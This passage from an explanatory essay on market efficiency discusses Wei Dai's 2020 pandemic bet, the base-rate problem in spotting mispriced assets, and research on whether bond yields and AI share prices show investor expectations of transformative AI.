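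Buffett's habits fit Samuelson's view rather well. He declined to predict the market as a whole and looked for pricing errors in single companies, where errors are rarer but traders correct them sooner.

### Who foresaw the pandemic crash?

In early 2020 some amateurs predicted the market. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, bought put options on the S&P 500 around 10 February, before the pandemic had spread widely outside China. The options would pay off if the index fell below 3,000 by 17 April. He posted his results in LessWrong's *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020) as they came in. At first he was down 40%. By the time he was up 700%, he wrote that this had settled the case against the efficient market hypothesis, "at least for me". Yudkowsky replied that his own faith in the hypothesis was shaken.

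Dai's two positions were later up 2,600% and 5,200%. He underestimated how quickly the American government would act to support the economy, so he sold too late and lost about 80% of his paper profits. He still ended up with about ten times his stake.

Dai reasoned that since his first option had become worth eight times what he paid, its original price must have implied less than a one-in-eight chance of such a bad outcome. This is right if that price was a fair average over everything that might happen. But he could have won a one-in-eight bet by luck. If a skilled forecaster would win such a bet half the time and an unskilled one an eighth of the time, a single win multiplies the odds that Dai was skilled by four. A reader who had thought there was a 1% chance he was skilled should raise it to about 4%.

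Even that is too generous for anyone who heard of Dai because he won, which is also the problem with Buffett's record. Defenders of the hypothesis on LessWrong pointed out that some investors are always expecting a crash, and are usually wrong. If 200 people had made bets like his at fair odds, about 25 would have had a similar story. Dai agreed that other people should give his win less weight as evidence for this reason. He also said luck had increased his profit, through events such as an oil dispute between Russia and Saudi Arabia and America's bungled test kits. His supporters replied that he had done well before, with cryptocurrency and internet domain names. Those earlier successes strengthen his case, but his supporters did not have a complete record of his bets.

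The defenders also argued that share prices had reflected a reasonable probability of disaster and had changed when the news did. Italy had only four known cases on 20 February, and earlier outbreaks such as SARS had faded without doing great damage elsewhere. Prices fell sharply in the last week of February, as it became clear that the virus was spreading in Europe.

Pandemics don't fit Yudkowsky's conditions for an efficient market well. They are too rare for traders to learn from their mistakes, and COVID-19 affected nearly every company at once. *Refactoring EMH* suggests that large funds usually win in normal times, but that small investors might have an advantage in such shocks because they can move quickly. This is plausible, but one pandemic isn't enough to confirm it.

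Investors who sold early also had to get back in. One told an acquaintance with some pride about selling in February 2020, but had never bought back in and had missed a year in which American shares returned about 21%.

Sumner wrote on Econlib in April 2020 that the episode should weaken belief in efficient markets "only a little bit". He admitted that he had been wrong to side with the market in February. But he couldn't see how to use the lesson, because well-informed people would sometimes see more clearly than the market and sometimes wrongly believe that they did, and he didn't know how to tell which was happening.

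### How many alarms are false?

An invented example shows how hard Sumner's question is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prices are wrong. A skilled analyst studies them all and flags 80% of the wrong ones, but also 10% of the right ones. She has flagged 40 wrong prices and 95 right ones, so only about 30% of her flags are correct.

The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Prices that are wrong | Wrong prices she flags | Right prices she flags | Flags that are correct |
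|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |

Learning to catch every error hardly helps her, because most of her flags would still be false alarms. Cutting her false alarm rate from 10% to 2% more than doubles the share of her flags that are correct. This is why Buffett's habit of passing over most deals makes sense, even if it meant missing some good ones.

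The last row supports Yudkowsky's method. She does best there, without getting any better at analysis, because she has moved to a market where 30% of prices are wrong. Yudkowsky's questions about who could correct an error can help find such markets, although traders won't be able to profit from some of the errors, as with the overpriced houses.

Knowing that markets are not always efficient gives the analyst little reason to trust any particular flag. In the first row, markets are sometimes inefficient and she is good at finding errors, yet about 70% of her flags are wrong. To learn which row she is in, she would have to record every flag before the outcome is known and count the failures too.

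## Do bond prices show how soon transformative AI will come?

Buffett refused to have an opinion on where interest rates would be a year later. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that long-term real interest rates (rates after expected inflation) would be high if investors thought transformative AI was near. Rates were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or the market was making an enormous mistake.

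### Why AI should raise interest rates

They started from a standard formula in economics:

*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate over some period, and *g* is the growth people expect over that period. ρ measures how much they discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. σ measures how much they dislike being poor now and rich later.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and may want to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders are scarce and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and his co-authors used 30% growth as their benchmark for "aligned" AI, which does what people want. In their data, real rates had never gone above 5%.

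"Unaligned" AI, which in their scenario kills everyone, raises rates through ρ. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity will die out next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. If you borrow $10 at zero interest, you will repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is a bargain until the interest rate reaches 100%. Investors who hope for AI and those who fear it should therefore both push rates up, and a forecaster doesn't need to know which group is right.

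They also built a model in which the arrival date of transformative AI was uncertain. They adapted forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, giving transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, then 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. The economy grew by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrived, after which there was a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. In the model, the 30-year real interest rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI was impossible. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

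A rough calculation shows where the extra three points come from. With those yearly chances, transformative AI has about a 37% chance of not arriving within 30 years. In most of the other cases, someone who bought a 30-year bond is either dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. At a rate of 2.8%, an investor would pay about $43 today for $100 in 30 years. If transformative AI were certain to kill everyone when it arrived, he would pay only 37% of that, or $16, which is a return of 6.3% a year. The model's rate was 5.8% if AI was certain to go well, so whether AI is aligned makes little difference to the rate.

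The date makes a large difference:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (the main forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The model is too crude to test the forecasts in the first two rows. Even without AI, its rate of 2.8% was 1.2 points too high, and a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds less than that. Chow and his co-authors knew that simple models like theirs overstate rates, so they relied on how much AI raised the model's rate instead of the rate itself. That works well enough for the last two rows, since a rise of 13 points would be hard to miss. But someone who thought there was a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 had no reason to change their mind because of bond prices.

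### A reasonable prior

They called market efficiency a "reasonable prior", meaning a starting belief that other evidence can change, and presented their argument as one model to consider among several. They wrote that the current price of a security is "almost certainly wrong", although nobody knows in which direction. This is close to Buffett's position, except that they started by trusting a price he wouldn't have tried to judge.

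Others have used the same evidence less carefully. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) arriving within 20 years. But a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year. Investors could be certain that AI would transform the economy in 2040 and still lend for one year at 1.2%. The paper also cites the 30-year rate, which is relevant.

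Chow and his co-authors offered two examples of market foresight. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, share prices apparently pointed to the company responsible before officials had said anything definite. In the 1950s, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after news of hydrogen bomb tests, although nobody had announced that the bombs used lithium. Both examples are famous because the market got them right, and both concern individual companies, which Samuelson thought markets price better than they price the economy as a whole.

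The history of interest rates is more relevant. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates tended to be followed by 10 to 20 years of fast growth. The periods overlapped and the four economies often grew together, so the points on the graph are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations would be. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), by the same three authors, added inflation forecasts for 89 countries and used news about patents to isolate changes in expected growth. It again found that higher expected growth raised long-term real rates. This is good support for the formula at ordinary growth rates, but there are no data to test it at 30% growth.

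### Why investors might not correct the price

Some readers doubted that anyone had set this price with AI in mind. One commenter on the post by Chow and colleagues argued that trading firms' internal messages would contain nothing about AI timelines and interest rates, so the price couldn't contain any information about them. Others found this hard to believe of such a heavily discussed industry, and pointed out that people at the trading firm Jane Street read LessWrong. But another commenter said that Jane Street doesn't make years-long bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and persuade someone to put up hundreds of millions of dollars. So traders may have thought about AI without affecting bond prices.

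A correct minority may also have too little money to move bond prices. Investors can sell government bonds short, which they can't do with Yudkowsky's overpriced houses. But private investors held about $17 trillion of American government bonds, and large institutions could buy whatever the minority sold. The first sellers profit only if others come to agree with them, so they have less reason to sell if they expect opinion to stall for several years.

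*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply on the same forum, objects that even a winning bet is useless. The bet "ties up your capital until it loses its value", because by then you are either dead or so rich that you don't need the money. An investor who expects transformative AI soon should therefore spend more now rather than bet, but one person's spending is too small to move interest rates.

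The original post had already partly answered this. A bet on rising rates pays off when other investors change their minds, which could be years before transformative AI arrives. If long-term rates rose by three percentage points, a fund holding long inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had sold it short would gain. Chow and his co-authors estimated that roughly $1 trillion was at stake in American government bonds. They admitted that the bet was risky, because rates might fall first and force the investor to give up, or a hostile AI might kill everyone overnight before other investors changed their minds.

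They also suggested borrowing now and spending the money, for example on AI safety research. This makes sense even if the market never corrects itself, because the borrower expects to be either dead or rich when the debt comes due. It is a good answer for a charity or billionaire who can borrow for decades at close to the government's rate, but few people can. So the objection that winnings would be useless fails if opinion changes gradually, and is strongest if AI arrives suddenly. The shortage of money from patient investors seems a more serious problem, since it could keep rates too low in either case.

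### Models in which AI lowers interest rates

All of these objections assume that rates ought to rise. The economist Caleb Maresca has built one model in which rates rise and another in which they don't.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over workers' jobs and that each household will control a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Even moderate versions of this assumption raise interest rates substantially before the technology arrives. In Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the rate on safe assets instead falls to near zero, even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.

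The difference arises because the people who get rich may not be the people who buy bonds. Suppose AI makes shareholders rich while workers, who keep their savings in safe bonds, expect to lose their wages. The bond rate then depends on how fast the workers expect their consumption to grow. If they expect it to shrink by 1% a year, the simple formula with ρ at 1% and σ at 1 gives a real rate of zero, however fast the whole economy grows. Maresca's model is more elaborate but is based on the same idea.

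In 2023, Chow and his co-authors thought inequality would dampen the rise in rates but not prevent it, because rich people's wishes count for more in a market and the newly rich would want to borrow. In Maresca's 2026 model, shares return over 20 percentage points a year more than safe assets. People would probably borrow cheaply to buy shares until that gap narrowed, unless shares had become frighteningly risky or lenders turned them down. Sumner says on his Substack that he doesn't find the assumptions about income distribution in such models plausible.

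Uncertainty can also hold rates down, because people save more when they don't know what is coming. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, describes a model by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter in which an AI boom raises average growth from 2% to 7% but raises the safe interest rate by only half a percentage point. With σ at 1, the simple formula would give a rise of five points. If the Wachters are right, bond prices could show little sign of a very large boom.

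### What bonds did when new AI models came out

Another approach is to look at how interest rates move when investors learn something about AI, rather than at whether rates are high enough. The July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on American government bonds fell around these dates, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

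They then used Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users predict when the first general AI system will appear. The typical predicted date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily have been chance.

To check whether the overall pattern was luck, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real release dates. In the 15 trading days on either side of a date, the random sets produced changes as large as the real ones about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%. For the good-news releases alone, the figures were 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one. This is fairly good evidence, but 16 of the 30 dates were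 in 2025, so the longer windows overlap heavily and it is hard to tell which release caused which change.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. If investors thought AI was irrelevant to the wider economy, a new chatbot should not affect the price of a 20-year government bond. But yields fell after the releases, while the simple formula predicts that good news about AI will raise them. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's own simple model implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the reduction in expected growth would add up to 1.5 points, which is most of a rich economy's normal growth. It is hard to believe that investors became that gloomy because AI was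 improving faster than expected, and Andrews and Farboodi also look for other explanations.

One explanation is Maresca's. Another is that AI makes rich people richer and they save much of the gain in safe bonds. A third is that faster growth would help the American government pay its debts, which would make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the third, because the cost of insuring against an American default hardly changed. None of the three explains why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may still have been mildly good news, since forecasters hardly ever became less confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

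An earlier version of the paper covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. In it, Andrews and Farboodi used the simple model to interpret the falls in yields as lower expected growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title "No". The later version covers more releases and separates good news from bad, but its main finding is the same fall in yields. Whether that fall shows that markets believe in transformative AI depends on the model used to interpret it, which is the joint hypothesis problem again.

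Chow and his co-authors have also revised their paper. The June 2026 version, now titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, still argues that both fast growth and extinction risk raise real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it also recognises that uncertainty can lower rates by making people save more, and its appendix lists models in which rates stay flat or fall as expected growth rises. One model has short-sighted households, while in another growth brings new kinds of goods, so people who are already rich still have something to save for. The 2023 post's claim that "every mainstream economic model" implied high rates therefore looks too strong.

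### Why real rates have risen anyway

Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the American 30-year real rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years. The rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Someone who bet against long inflation-linked bonds then would have profited from a fall of roughly 23% in the bonds' price, before subtracting the interest owed on the borrowed bonds.

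The rise of 1.15 points is weak evidence that investors have started to take transformative AI into account, even though it is almost exactly what the 2023 model predicts if they go from ignoring it to giving it a 20% chance by 2043. Real rates had already risen by two points during 2022, which the original post attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Halperin still thinks fighting inflation is probably the main reason rates are higher than during the pandemic. He says current rates are evidence against 30% growth in the next decade or so, but admits it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected 5% growth.

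AI may also be raising rates because technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Halperin thinks this borrowing has probably pushed rates up already. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, agrees that it puts upward pressure on rates but finds that weaker investment in housing is offsetting the effect for now. Companies need only expect good profits to borrow like this, so their borrowing could raise rates even if nobody expects transformative AI.

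Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tested several explanations for the rise in the natural rate, which is roughly the short-term real rate investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. Their estimates of it had risen by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 or 2021, mostly by the end of 2023. The changes over the three days around each of 52 pieces of news about government budgets added up to about a fifth of the rise. The days around Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the days around 26 AI releases.

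They call the rise a puzzle. Their AI result agrees with Andrews and Farboodi's, but it is only partly independent because they took their release dates from that paper. Three-day windows would also miss investors who changed their minds slowly, for instance after using AI at work for a year. Federal Reserve officials disagree even about whether AI raises or lowers interest rates. Michael Barr, one of its governors, has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while its chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI holds down inflation and leaves room for lower rates.

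### Why AI shares are a different signal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* why they preferred interest rates to share prices. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear that AI will cause it lowers their price, while hope about AI may raise it, and the two effects can cancel out.

Even hope has an uncertain effect. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, we can put *r* = ρ + σ*g* into the earlier formula for dividends and prices, *D*/*P* = *r* − *g*, and get

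*D*/*P* = ρ + (σ − 1)*g*

If σ is 1, expected growth doesn't affect *D*/*P*, because higher interest rates exactly cancel the benefit of higher future dividends. If σ is 2 and ρ is 1%, raising expected growth from 2% to 5% doubles *D*/*P* from 3% to 6%, so the price of a share paying a $3 dividend falls from $100 to $50.

This applies to shares as a whole, but a commenter on the same piece argued that chip makers could still do better than the average investment if investors began to expect transformative AI. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, rose by about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, turning $1,000 into about $9,200. The same amount in the S&P 500, with dividends reinvested, grew to about $1,580. But Nvidia stands out in hindsight, and people who bet on AI in 2022 could easily have picked something else.

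The rise in Nvidia's share price shows that investors came to expect much higher profits from AI chips, but those profits don't require the whole economy to grow by 30% a year. Halperin thinks it's quite possible that AI companies will make a lot of money in a boom like the one in the late 1990s, without the economy growing anywhere near that fast in the next five years.
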